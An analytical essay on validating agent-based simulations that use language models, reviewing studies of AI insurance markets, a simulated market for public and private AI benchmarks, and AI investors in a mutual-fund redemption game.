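In the insurance simulation, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides for each firm whether to adopt an AI tool, keep it, and seek insurance. The simulation covers 300 days in 100 rounds. For each of three random seeds, the researchers ran the market with and without insurance, using the same firms and accidents in both runs, as Troost and colleagues recommend.

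With insurance, 84.38 per cent of firms used AI at the end of the runs, compared with 74.97 per cent without it. There were 13 bankruptcies across the three runs without insurance and 4 across the three with it, an average of 4.33 and 1.33 per run.

The adoption gap was 5.9, 13.4 and 8.9 percentage points in the three pairs, and the paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.025. With only three pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 0.1 to 18.7 points. All three pairs also use the same 300 firm profiles and apparently the same accident records, so they differ less than three separate economies would. Running more seeds would narrow the interval, but would only give a more precise estimate of how this program behaves.

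The accidents are the most original part of the design because the researchers measured a failure rate instead of inventing one. They had an AI agent tidy folders, update spreadsheets and draft emails in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it could do no real damage. A checking program found incidents in 5,796 of the 68,058 small office tasks, or 8.5 per cent. This is real evidence about how one AI system fails, which most simulations of AI risk don't have.

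A fixed price list sets the base cost of each failure, such as $300 for an incomplete task and $12,000 for a destructive file operation. When an agent deletes the wrong files during a clean-up at a firm with median cash, average dependence on AI and the safest vendor, the program multiplies the $12,000 by 1.3 for the type of task, 0.62 for the vendor, 0.89 for the firm's dependence, 2.3 for general scaling and 6.5 for severity. The firm loses about $131,000, compared with the $255,000 in cash that the average firm starts with. Without the severity multiplier, the loss would be about $20,000, which would threaten few firms' survival. The designers therefore decided how often deleted files ruin a firm, and so how much insurance could prevent, although the rate of deletions was measured in the sandbox.

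### Which tests could have failed

Passing a test is evidence for a model only if the model could have failed it. The paper presents a long list of diagnostics as validation of the firms' behaviour, and the table sorts the main ones by that criterion.

| Reported finding | What the program does | Could the test have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms consider three vendors, not all four | Shows each firm exactly three | No |
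| Firms review contracts only when they expire | Opens the review only at expiry | No |
| Firms choose cheaper policies with lower deductibles | Picks the policy by a formula that penalises price and deductible | Hardly |
| Adoption follows an S-curve, not a straight line | Makes adoption easier as time passes and neighbours adopt | Hardly |
| More firms adopt when insurance is available | Makes adoption easier when insurance is available | Yes, but the rules favour success |
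| Firms rate adoption higher when neighbours have adopted | Gives the language model the neighbours' adoption rate and the score it needs | Yes, but the prompt favours success |
| About 95 per cent of firms that renew keep their vendor | Names the current vendor but gives it no bonus | Yes |
| Large firms adopt more than medium ones, and medium more than small | Has no adoption rule based on size, though fees weigh more on small firms | Yes |

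The finding on neighbours shows that the language model may contribute little to a result even when the test of that result could have failed. For each adoption decision, the model gives a score between 0 and 1, and the program accepts the decision only if the score meets a threshold. The score is only 0.013 to 0.027 higher for a firm whose neighbours have all adopted than for one with no adopting neighbours, while the program lowers the threshold by up to about 0.15 as neighbours adopt. Most of the imitation in this market therefore comes from a formula that the designers wrote.

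The researchers also built part of the main result into the program. When insurance is unavailable, the program reduces the weight of neighbours' adoption by up to 20 per cent and removes a small discount on the required score. Compensation for losses could still matter a great deal. The researchers could test this by keeping the payouts and switching off these adjustments, but they don't report such a run.

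The size ordering is a better test, since European statistics show larger firms adopting AI more often. The simulated firms followed this order in about 76 per cent of the later rounds in two of the three seeds, and in 33 per cent in the third. A random ordering would match 17 per cent of the time. The simulation passed on the order, though not on the actual adoption rates.

The researchers also replaced the language model with written rules and kept insurance available. Adoption was 75.84 per cent, and only 41.42 per cent of firms had insurance at the end, compared with 82.14 per cent under the language model. An average of 4.67 firms went bankrupt. The insured market with written rules had about as many adopters and bankruptcies as the *uninsured* market with the language model. The researchers call this comparison a validation check, but it includes no real firms, so it can't establish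 which version is more realistic. It does show that structural uncertainty about how firms decide matters at least as much here as insurance.

Finally, they changed one mechanism at a time in 14 pairs of runs. Insurance raised adoption every time, by between 3.85 and 12.59 points, and never increased bankruptcies. But they changed the value of AI, the size of losses and the price of insurance by only about 10 per cent each, although nobody knows any of them that precisely. They kept the severity multiplier and the adoption rules fixed.

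All 14 pairs used the first seed, for which the gap under standard settings was 5.92 points. Thirteen of the 14 changes made it larger. A sparser network of neighbours raised it to 12.59 and a denser one to 12.21. Because the gap roughly doubled in both cases, chance is a more likely explanation than network density, but one pair of runs per setting isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

### Why language models make validation harder

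Neither simulator's validation is unusually weak. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM-driven agents interact. It sorted their validation methods into five kinds, and some studies had more than one main method. Fourteen studies mainly checked whether the simulation reproduced well-known social patterns. Twelve relied on the judgement of people or another language model, and twelve compared the output with data from humans. Two used comparison with other models, and one used internal consistency. Fifteen studies had only subjective evidence. One person did all the classification, a limitation noted in the review, so the counts may be slightly off.

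The wage-gap paper relies mostly on internal consistency, which Larooij and Törnberg consider closer to verification than to validation. The insurance paper also uses social patterns and a comparison with another model. Neither paper compares its agents with real workers or firms, apart from the starting population and the broad direction of a few patterns.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make this old problem worse. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt may produce different answers. A model playing a member of a social group often produces an exaggerated stereotype. Models are also least reliable in situations unlike those in their training data, and simulations of future AI harms consist largely of such situations.

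They also warn of data leakage, in which a model repeats published findings from its training data. The insurance paper describes a firm that buys cover to "sleep better" although nothing has gone wrong, and treats this as evidence for prospect theory, according to which people give too much weight to unlikely disasters. But the language model's training data probably includes a great deal about prospect theory, so its answer might reflect what economists write about insurance rather than what firms do.

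The number of model decisions required is a more practical obstacle. The insurance simulation needed about 44,000 per run. The Sobol analysis of the tumour model used 6,144 parameter combinations, and applying the same design to the insurance simulation would require about 270 million decisions. This helps explain why the insurance study used only 14 pairs.

There is nevertheless a good case for LLM-driven agents. Written rules can be just as arbitrary. In the rule-based version of the insurance market, a firm's chance of adopting AI depends on about a dozen coefficients for which the paper cites no data on real firms. A language model can also respond to information that is hard to express as a formula. For example, a ministry could show simulated managers the text of a proposed law on AI incidents and have them discuss it. Larooij and Törnberg also credit the field with some progress, since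 about half the studies they reviewed include objective evidence from outside the model, while older agent-based models often relied on informal arguments about plausibility.

Researchers can also put the same question to a language model and to people, an advantage that seems to me underused. One study in the review did this for herding on Reddit, where early votes on a post influence later ones, and found that LLM-driven agents followed the crowd more than humans did. An error like that would badly distort a simulation of AI adoption, but researchers can measure it.

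### Bounding the gap in a new scenario

Suppose a research team has compared simulated and human answers to several hundred questions and now wants to use the simulation for a question that it hasn't put to people. An average error over the old questions would hide the few on which the simulation was badly wrong. Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, instead estimate how large the gap is likely to be for any given share of questions. In their main application, the method works as follows:

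1. For each old question, collect answers from a sample of people and from the simulator, and average each set.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the average answer of the whole human population.
3. Find the point in this interval that is farthest from the simulated average, and record the distance as the worst-case gap.
4. Sort the worst-case gaps of all the questions and read off the percentile needed.

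Suppose answers run from −1 to 1, and 500 people average 0.20 while the simulator averages 0.50. With the settings in the paper, the interval for the human population is about 0.20 ± 0.105 and contains the true average at least 87 per cent of the time. The observed gap is 0.30, but the worst-case gap is 0.405. (Iyengar and colleagues square the gaps, which doesn't change their order.)

To get a bound that holds for 90 per cent of questions, the team has to use a percentile of the worst-case gaps slightly above the 90th, because some of the intervals don't contain the true value. Among the tenth of questions with the largest true gaps, the worst-case gap is at least as large as the true one for at least 87 per cent of questions, on average. So at least 8.7 per cent of all worst-case gaps are as large as the 90th percentile of the true gaps, and the team can use the 91.3rd percentile of the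 worst-case gaps as its bound. If that bound is 0.4 and the simulator averages 0.1 on a new question, the human average probably lies between −0.3 and 0.5.

Iyengar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. For each question, they used 200 simulated answers and a sample of up to 500 people. All four models beat random guessing on more than 80 per cent of questions but did badly on the hardest ones. GPT-4o had the smallest gaps between simulated and human answers throughout. On another dataset, several language models did worse than random guessing.

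The survey had up to 96,220 respondents per question, so the researchers could treat the full results as the truth and check their bound against them. The bound was far too cautious with 50 people per question but much tighter with 500 or more.

The method assumes nothing about how the simulator works, but it does assume that the old and new questions are independent draws from the same population. Its guarantee is strong only when there are many questions. The published curves use a formula for an unlimited number of questions, and the exact theorem gives a much weaker guarantee with 235 questions and 95 per cent confidence. A team that aimed to cover 90 per cent of new questions would have to use the largest worst-case gap in its data, and even then the theorem would guarantee coverage of only about 80 per cent.

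A future AI crisis is also unlikely to resemble a random draw from past survey questions. Iyengar and colleagues say their guarantees don't yet cover such shifts, or simulations that unfold over time. In the wage-gap simulation, a mistaken choice in the first year changes the worker's wage and occupation in the second, so a bound on the error in single answers doesn't bound the error in the wage gap after five years. The method would still have been useful before the first run. The researchers could have described a few hundred work situations to real Chinese workers, asked what they would do, and compared their answers with GLM-4-Flash's. This would only test the model against what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do.

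### Letting the language model write the rules

A modeller can also use a language model to draft explicit rules, and leave it out of the simulation. She might give it studies of how managers reacted to past data breaches and ask for ten different rules for how a firm responds to an AI incident, each written as a few lines of code with the evidence behind it. One rule might make the firm wait three months, and another might make it add a human check.

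She can then read every rule, correct it and test it like any other part of an agent-based model. History matching can discard the rules that don't fit the available data, as it did with most of the 16 versions of the Scottish farm model. The remaining rules run without calls to a language model, so she can afford thousands of runs for a sensitivity analysis. The results also don't change when the language model's developer releases a new version.

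The modeller gives up some flexibility, since a written rule can't react to the text of a new law. She also has to check the assistant's sources, because language models sometimes invent them, and ten drafts may all be versions of the same textbook idea. If several rules survive and recommend different policies, she will need new data on how managers behave. But she will at least know which rules disagree, whereas the wage-gap study could show only that four language models gave four different answers.

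## A simulated market for AI evaluations

AI developers usually publish a new model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Customers use the scores to choose a model and investors use them to decide whom to fund, so developers have good reason to train for the tests. Evaluators can respond by keeping their tests private. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate this market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to find out whether private tests make scores a better guide to what users get.

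No real market has switched all its tests from public to private, so they have no real outcome to compare with their simulated result. Instead, they label the evidence behind each assumption and test which of the simulator's components produce the result.

### What each actor sees

A run covers 40 months. Six fictional AI companies compete for 51 groups of consumers, and each month they divide their budgets between research, safety and product. An evaluator scores their models and publishes a leaderboard. Accidents happen at random, a news outlet reports on the month, and then consumers, a regulator and four types of funder respond. In the main runs, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, and everything else follows written rules. In a second version, all decisions follow written rules.

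Each company's model has six capabilities (reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication, and agentic work such as using tools), each measured from 0 to 1. Each benchmark has six weights, which set how much each capability counts toward the score. No actor can see the capability values or the weights. A company sees the leaderboard, its market share, its own accidents, the headlines, and a list of the three capabilities its users need most. When its scores differ from what it expected, it uses a fixed rule to update its estimate of each benchmark's weights. The regulator sees scores, market shares and accident counts, but not how satisfied consumers are. Funders can also see what other funders paid. Consumers rely partly on the leaderboard and partly on their own experience.

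Researchers cannot observe true capability in a real market either, but in the simulator they can look it up and calculate exactly how far a score differs from it.

### How the gap is computed

The simulator multiplies each capability by a weight and adds up the results. It uses the benchmark's weights to calculate the score and the consumers' needs to calculate satisfaction:

score = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₆w₆ + random error

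satisfaction = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c₆n₆

gap = score − satisfaction

Here c stands for the model's capabilities, w for the benchmark's weights and n for the consumers' needs. The evaluator publishes each company's best score so far. Satisfaction is a weighted average over consumer groups, with more weight on larger groups and on groups whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests.

Suppose a medical benchmark gives 80 per cent of its weight to knowledge and 20 per cent to reasoning. A model with 0.5 for knowledge, 0.7 for reasoning and 0.4 for safety scores 0.54. Its users weight knowledge at 50 per cent, reasoning at 20 per cent and safety at 30 per cent, so their satisfaction is 0.51 and the gap between score and satisfaction is 0.03.

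In this simulator, making a benchmark private changes its weights somewhat. If the private version moves 15 percentage points of weight from knowledge to reasoning, the same model scores 0.57. Its users are no better off, but the gap doubles to 0.06. If the weight had moved from a strong capability to a slightly weaker one, the score would have fallen and the gap narrowed.

### Ten gaps narrow and three widen

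Dave and colleagues compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private, using the same ten seeds for both. The gap shrank on ten benchmarks. On the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, it widened in all ten seeds.

The clinical and legal benchmarks mainly test knowledge. Across all 13 benchmarks, however, reasoning has an average weight of about 26 per cent and knowledge 16 per cent, so companies that follow the leaderboard become better at reasoning. The private versions then move some credit from knowledge to reasoning, as in the medical example, which raises scores without benefiting users.

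Dave and colleagues conclude that the gap between score and satisfaction widens when the private weights favour the capabilities that companies have built up. This works as a rule of thumb when the score starts above satisfaction. If the score starts well below satisfaction, a rise in the score narrows the gap. They acknowledge in an appendix that whether a shift widens or narrows the gap depends on which of the two starts higher.

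### Labelling assumptions by their evidence

The paper labels the assumptions behind this result as calibrated, anchored or stipulated. The researchers fitted the calibrated assumptions to outside data. Data or earlier studies support the general form of the anchored assumptions. The researchers chose the stipulated assumptions for stated reasons but without direct evidence. Some assumptions have one label for their general form and another for their exact values.

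| Assumption | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private scores appear every three months | Calibrated | How often eight AI developers improved their best scores on 20 benchmarks |
| The companies' starting capabilities | Anchored | Benchmark results from 2023 |
| Which needs matter most to each profession | Anchored | Surveys and reports on how professions use AI |
| How far private weights should differ from public ones | Anchored | Score differences between related real tests |
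| Which capabilities gain or lose weight in the private version | Stipulated | None; the researchers wrote the weights by hand |
| What each benchmark rewards | Stipulated | The researchers' judgement, guided by a similar real benchmark |

Such a table is more useful than a general statement that a model is "grounded in data", because it shows which parts of the model are based on data. Only the reporting delay is calibrated, and a later test shows that it has almost no effect on the result. Every score and gap depends on the benchmark weights, which are stipulated.

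The distance between public and private weights also has weaker support than its "anchored" label suggests. Dave and colleagues measure it by the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they reward entirely different capabilities. Their target for private tests is 0.85, based on how strongly models' scores on related benchmarks correlate. But scores can correlate strongly even when the weights are very different. If one general ability raised all of a model's capabilities together, two benchmarks with a cosine of 0 would still rank the models in the same order. Most of the weights they wrote also miss the target, with a median cosine of 0.91 and a range of 0.76 to 0.94 across individual benchmarks.

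### Planners that share the same scoring rules

Dave and colleagues repeated the experiment with rule-based planners, which need little enough compute to run with 50 seeds. On 12 of 13 benchmarks, the gap moved in the same direction as it had with the language model. The exception was a test of resistance to adversarial attacks, where both changes were close to zero. Runs with two other language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, used three seeds each and showed broadly the same pattern.

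This agreement is evidence that the result doesn't depend on how a language model interprets its prompt. The rule-based planners have no information about whether a benchmark is public or private, so the result can arise without any clever response to private tests. But agreement between two models can test only the components in which they differ. If the clinical benchmark's weights are wrong, both versions contain the error and will produce the same mistaken gap.

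Dave and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions share the scoring rules. The versions also share much of the process by which capabilities grow. In both, a formula aims four fifths of the research effort at what the company believes the benchmarks reward, and the same rule updates those beliefs. The planners mainly choose how to divide the budget, and the language model can also change which benchmarks have priority.

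To see how much the shared scoring rules contribute, the researchers scored the final capabilities from the rule-based runs twice, once with the public weights and once with the private weights. Changing the weights alone produced 93 to 96 per cent of the total shift. The rest came from differences in how capabilities developed under private testing, so the two kinds of planner had little room to produce different results.

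Sonnet's written reasoning shows that it understood the rules. In about a third of monthly plans, it mentioned private testing or the reporting delay for that testing, often to explain why scores hadn't moved. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often treat believable agents as evidence for the simulation as a whole. Here, the companies' sensible reasoning doesn't show whether the benchmark weights are right.

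Comparing planners is more informative when the outcome depends on their decisions. In a side experiment, companies could pay for extra attempts at a test. Market concentration rose slightly with rule-based planners and fell in the two runs with language-model planners. Given the number of runs, either change could be due to chance, but a larger version of this comparison could show whether the choice of planner matters.

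### Removing one channel at a time

In the main comparison, private testing changes both the weights and how often the evaluator publishes scores. To separate the two effects, Dave and colleagues ran a condition that kept the public weights and changed only how often scores were published. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40 to 70 per cent of the language-model runs, roughly what chance would produce. With the private weights, nearly every benchmark's gap had moved in the same direction in all ten seeds. The stable pattern therefore comes from the change in weights.

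A further check supports this. The researchers moved the private weights further from the public ones in steps, and each benchmark's gap kept moving in its own direction.

The weights still combine several processes that the simulator can't separate. Developers may have trained on the published questions or practised the kind of task the benchmark uses. The evaluator may also have chosen private questions that test different skills. Dave and colleagues cite a study in which some models scored up to 16 percentage points higher on published questions than on equivalent new ones. Memorising answers raises scores only on the published questions, so scores should fall on private ones, whereas a change in weights can move scores either way.

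In the medical example, suppose memorised answers had raised the public score from 0.54 to 0.59, and the gap from 0.03 to 0.08. The private test would remove that 0.05, but its different weights, which reward reasoning, would still add 0.03, giving a score of 0.57 and a gap of 0.06. Switching to the private test would then narrow the gap, even though the change of weights alone widens it. The three widened gaps are therefore not a reason for an evaluator to publish clinical or legal tests.

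### What a null model is for

A null model leaves out the mechanism that a researcher believes is important. If it predicts the outcome as well as the full model does, the outcome is not evidence for that mechanism. For a simulator, a null model tests whether running the simulation adds anything to what its inputs already imply. The earlier calculation for the wage-gap simulation was a simple null model, because it nearly emptied the exposed jobs without any language model. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) similarly argues that, in simulations meant to explain social behaviour, components driven by language models should explain measurably more than minimal written rules do.

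In the evaluation market, private testing leaves satisfaction almost unchanged, because the capabilities hardly change. The shift in the gap is therefore approximately

change in gap = c₁(v₁ − w₁) + c₂(v₂ − w₂) + … + c₆(v₆ − w₆)

where v stands for the private weights and w for the public ones. With the average capabilities at the end of the runs, this formula gives the right direction for all 13 benchmarks. With the starting capabilities, it gives the wrong direction for three: safety evaluation, clinical reasoning and instruction following. Over the 40 months, average capability rises from 0.36 to 0.58, and some capabilities grow faster than others.

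The simulation contributes the uneven growth that reverses three of the predictions. But that growth follows from rules the researchers wrote, including the one that ties most research to the benchmarks.

A fitted null model predicts each company's final capabilities from its starting capabilities and initial budget allocation, then puts them into the formula. Over 208 comparisons from language-model runs, this recovered 97.4 per cent of the variance in the shifts. Using the simulation's final capabilities instead recovered 97.6 per cent, so by this measure 40 months of decisions by a language model added 0.2 percentage points.

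That figure overstates how redundant the simulation is. The null model was fitted to earlier runs of the simulator, so it already reflected how capabilities grow. Most of the variance is also between benchmarks, and both predictions use the same fixed weights for each one. Suppose private testing lowers one gap by 0.10 and raises another by 0.10 on average, while individual runs differ from these averages by about 0.01. Someone who knew only the two averages would recover 99 per cent of the variance without explaining why runs differed. Dave and colleagues make the same point and conclude that the comparison doesn't measure what the 40 months add. A better test would subtract each benchmark's average shift and then compare how well each model predicts the remaining differences.

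The 97 per cent still shows that a reader who accepts the weights and the growth rules can work out the main result with a short formula, and that checking those two inputs is more useful than running the market again.

### Other benchmarks and other consumers

Which gaps widen depends partly on the list of benchmarks. Dave and colleagues tried nine versions of the list with rule-based planners, with 30 seeds each. With the standard list, the clinical gap widened in 97 per cent of seeds and the legal gap in 93 per cent. When the market opened with an additional benchmark for specialist expertise, neither gap widened in any seed. A plausible reason is that this benchmark gave companies an early incentive to build up knowledge, so moving credit to reasoning no longer raised their scores. The instruction-following gap widened in every seed with every list.

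The results also depend on which consumers the gap is measured against. If it is measured only against consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results reverse. The gaps for general capability and both coding benchmarks widen instead of narrowing, and the gap for instruction following narrows. With consumers who value all six capabilities equally, only one result changes.

For consumers whose needs exactly match a benchmark's public weights, the public score equals their satisfaction, apart from random error. A private test that changes the weights can only make the score less accurate for them, so in this simulator it harms these consumers more than any others. Real private tests might still help them by removing memorised answers, which the simulator doesn't represent separately.

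### Accidents and untested combinations

The simulator's accident rates rest on little data. Each company's monthly chance of an accident starts from a base of 20 per cent, falls with the share of its budget spent on safety, and rises with its market share. In the first month, a company with 40 per cent of the market that spends 20 per cent of its budget on safety has a chance of about 13 per cent, which falls to about 7 per cent if it doubles the safety share. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, informed the base rate, but no data establish how much safety spending helps. The paper's table of assumptions labels the base rate as stipulated, while other passages list it among the values that rest on outside data. The table's label is correct because the database doesn't record how many systems ran without an accident, which is needed to calculate a rate.

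To decide how simulated customers react to accidents, the researchers looked at other industries. After the crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing's share of combined deliveries of the 737 and Airbus's competing A320 family fell from 48 per cent in 2018 to 9 per cent in 2020, and recovered only to 31 per cent by 2024. Simulated companies also lose customers for a long time after a serious accident. The researchers had such cases in mind when they wrote the rules, so they classify this pattern as a design target, and the resemblance can't count as a test.

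Accidents strongly affect which company wins the market. Orion Labs, for example, finished with between 7 and 81 per cent of customers across 50 runs, depending largely on when its first critical accident occurred. Accidents affect the gap much less, since it leaves out their direct effect on satisfaction. The limited accident data therefore weaken conclusions about market concentration more than they weaken the finding on private tests.

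Dave and colleagues varied the weights, the benchmark list and several other features separately, but not all the parameters together. They call a sensitivity analysis of the full joint parameter space computationally intractable. An exhaustive search would be, but the Cornell epidemic modellers covered their parameter ranges with 2,000 Latin hypercube samples. A language-model run of the evaluation market costs one or two dollars and a rule-based run about a thousandth of that, so 2,000 rule-based runs would cost a few dollars.

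The private weights would be even easier to test. In the rule-based runs, these weights barely affect capabilities, so the researchers could save the final capabilities and score them with thousands of random sets of weights without rerunning the market. If about ten gaps narrowed with most sets, the main result would no longer depend on the 13 sets they wrote by hand.

### An audit of the language-model actors

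Dave and colleagues also checked their design against *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which sets out six requirements for social simulations with language models. The agents should have varied profiles, interact with each other, remember what happened and not know what the study is testing. Their instructions should not push them towards a result, and the researchers should compare the outcome with data on real people. A review that applied these principles to 576 studies found that only 14 met all six. When the reviewers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, many of the reported effects disappeared or reversed.

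The simulated companies have distinct identities, keep notes from earlier months and respond to each other through public scores and news. Their instructions describe public and private tests in neutral terms and never suggest exploiting them. This is good evidence that the simulation meets the first four requirements.

The case for the fifth requirement is weaker. Dave and colleagues argue that the companies don't know the study's purpose because the prompts use fictional names and avoid words such as "gaming". The review applied a stricter test by showing the instructions to six language models and asking them to guess the aim. They guessed correctly 65 per cent of the time across the 576 studies. Dave and colleagues don't report trying this, although their prompts explain in detail how public and private tests differ. For the sixth requirement, they point to design choices modelled on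 real behaviour, such as news stories that fade gradually. These choices make the simulation more realistic but are not a comparison of its results with data.

These gaps only slightly weaken the finding on private tests, since rule-based planners produced nearly the same result. They would matter more in a study of how companies try to outwit an evaluator. The neutral instructions also limit the finding to companies not told to work out the private weights and train for them.

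### Testing the hypothesis on real leaderboards

Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses. They rely on the simulator only for the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions, and treat the sizes of the effects as products of their chosen parameters. Even the directions can't be checked against real data, because nobody can observe true capability and no real evaluator has changed the privacy of a whole set of benchmarks while keeping everything else the same. In Sargent's terms, the system is not observable, which rules out the most convincing kind of validation.

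Researchers can still test parts of the hypothesis, and could begin with what real benchmarks reward. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden abilities that explain why some models do well on the same questions. Of the six structures compared, one with a general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, but only slightly better than one with six unrelated abilities.

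This is relevant to the simulator because changing the weights matters only if models are better at some things than others. If a single ability explained everything, private weights would add only random error. The specific abilities make the effect possible, and Hardy and colleagues also found that progress on one benchmark can accompany worse performance on another. But they did not compare public and private versions of the same test, so their analysis can't show whether making a test private changes what it rewards.

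An evaluator could test the simulator's explanation by giving the same models both the public and the private questions of a clinical benchmark and releasing the results for each question. If Dave and colleagues are right about clinical tests, models that are strong in reasoning but weak in medical knowledge should do relatively better on the private questions. The comparison should include models trained before the public questions appeared, because memorised answers could otherwise hide the difference. If these models rank the same on both sets, the private test probably rewards the same skills as the public one, and the explanation fails for that benchmark.

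Testing the gap itself also requires a measure of satisfaction that doesn't come from benchmarks. An evaluator with several public tests could make them private one at a time, in random order, while clinicians, lawyers and programmers rated the models on tasks from their own work without knowing which model they were using. The hypothesis would predict, for each test, whether the scores move closer to those ratings or further away.

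## AI investors in a run on a fund

A language model that plays a Chinese worker may choose differently from real Chinese workers. Researchers avoid this problem when they study how AI systems themselves behave, because they can put the actual systems into the simulation. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues used this approach in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, to test whether AI investors would start a run on a mutual fund.

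### The redemption game

Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund. Thirty of them are active and must decide, without consulting each other, whether to redeem their share now or stay. The other 20 always stay. Anyone who redeems gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it must sell in a hurry. Those who stay divide what is left after it has earned a return:

payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

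W is the number of investors who redeem. The fundamental, θ, measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.6. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 1.20, which is more than the 1 from redeeming. If the 29 other active investors all redeem, staying pays only 0.79, so redeeming is better. The tipping point is 20 redemptions by others. The theory therefore allows two outcomes, because the active investors will all stay if they all expect the others to stay, and will all redeem if they all expect the others to redeem.

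When θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody redeems. When θ is above about 0.76 (the paper gives 0.77), staying pays more than 1 even if everyone else redeems. Two outcomes are possible only between these bounds.

The bounds follow from the payoffs alone, so the researchers knew before the first run what investors who maximise their expected return would do. If an AI investor does something else, they learn something about that system. The wage-gap simulation had no such benchmark. But this benchmark describes the game, which omits much of what happens in real funds. For example, the fund in the main game always pays in full, while the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that some retail funds limited redemptions when requests rose.

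The theory makes two more predictions. The first is for a case where θ is instead the probability that the fund pays those who stay, and they get nothing if it defaults. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors who care only about averages should not change their behaviour. The second is for a case where nobody sees θ and each investor gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of it. Because investors can't be sure what the others have seen, only one outcome is possible: everyone redeems if their own signal is below a threshold, which is about 0.57 with these payoffs.

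### How the two kinds of investor behaved

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI system. One uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Without access to the payoff formula, a Q-learning investor keeps a running estimate of what redeeming and staying have paid at each level of θ, and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They trained 30 such investors together for 500,000 games and repeated the training 25 times.

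The language-model investors were separate calls to DeepSeek's R1-0528. Each received the rules and the payoff formula in a short prompt, reasoned in writing, and answered "redeem" or "stay". The researchers ran three rounds and tested both kinds of investor at 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1.

In the simplest version of the game, all investors of both kinds redeemed when θ was low and stayed when it was high. Between the bounds, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56. Some of the language models redeemed while others stayed, although they had identical prompts and the researchers had set the randomness of their answers to zero. Tiny numerical differences remain between calls, and Anand and colleagues think these were enough to change which of several valid lines of reasoning a model followed, since it had no grounds for choosing one.

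When the fund could default, the language models behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning investors redeemed far more, even at some values of θ above 0.77, where staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

Private signals made the language models reason more alike. In a round with θ at 0.55 and signals that could be off by up to 0.05, all 30 assumed that the others would redeem below some threshold. Sixteen redeemed, while the theoretical threshold implies about 22 on average. Chance variation in the signals would rarely produce a gap this large, so some of the models may have used a lower threshold. Agreement on a threshold also doesn't make the fund safe. When θ is between 0.50 and 0.57, the theory predicts that at least half the active investors will redeem, on average, even though the fund would have paid everyone more if they had stayed.

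*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for the bank's research bulletin, describes Q-learning investors as unresponsive to private signals. The working paper, however, reports that inaccurate signals made them redeem more often.

### How a few defaults cause a run

Suppose θ is 0.8, so the fund defaults in one game out of five. If everyone stays, staying pays 2 in the other four, or 1.6 on average. After each game in which it stays, a Q-learning investor updates its estimate:

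new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

If the estimate starts at 1.6, one default lowers it to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94. The investor then redeems, because redeeming always pays 1. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but this is likely to happen at some point over thousands of games at this level of θ.

An investor that redeems doesn't observe what staying would have paid, so its estimate of that payoff stays at 0.94 however well the fund does. Only a random choice to stay can correct the estimate. The program makes every choice at random at the start of training, but fewer than 1 per cent by the end.

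Other investors make recovery harder. A default hits everyone who stayed, so their estimates fall together. Once the other 29 are redeeming, staying pays 1.31 if the fund survives and 1.05 on average. If an investor has correctly learned this value, one more default lowers its estimate back to 0.94. Anand and colleagues call the pattern the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself once and then avoided cold stoves too.

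The result depends on the settings. If the investor gave each new payoff a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, its estimate would fall from 1.6 to below 1 only after 47 consecutive defaults. In Anand and colleagues' tests at this θ, the slowest learners hardly redeemed during the simulation. When they let investors recover 0.75 after a default and kept the average return the same, the Q-learning investors stopped redeeming above the upper bound. The researchers acknowledge that steady experimentation would make the estimates more accurate, but they consider it unrealistic because experiments cost money. That may be true of live trading, though a firm could let its system experiment in a simulator first.

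The contrast is also hard to attribute to "architecture", the paper's word for how a system turns information into decisions, because the language models were given the payoff formula, while the Q-learning investors had to infer payoffs from experience. A language model that saw only a list of past payoffs might also become too cautious after a run of defaults. Testing this would help separate the effect of architecture from that of information.

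### Real choices in an assumed market

The experiment recorded real choices by R1-0528, which split at intermediate values of θ with these prompts. But a forecast for actual funds would need several facts that the experiment does not provide.

One unknown is the mix of AI systems that investors use. Every simulation contained only one kind of investor, and Anand and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work. Suppose θ is 0.6 and some of the active investors are Q-learners that redeem out of learned caution. If there are ten of them and everyone else stays, staying pays 1.13, so the others are better off staying. If there are 21, staying pays 0.98, so the others are better off redeeming too. The mix can therefore determine whether the fund suffers a run, but nobody has measured it.

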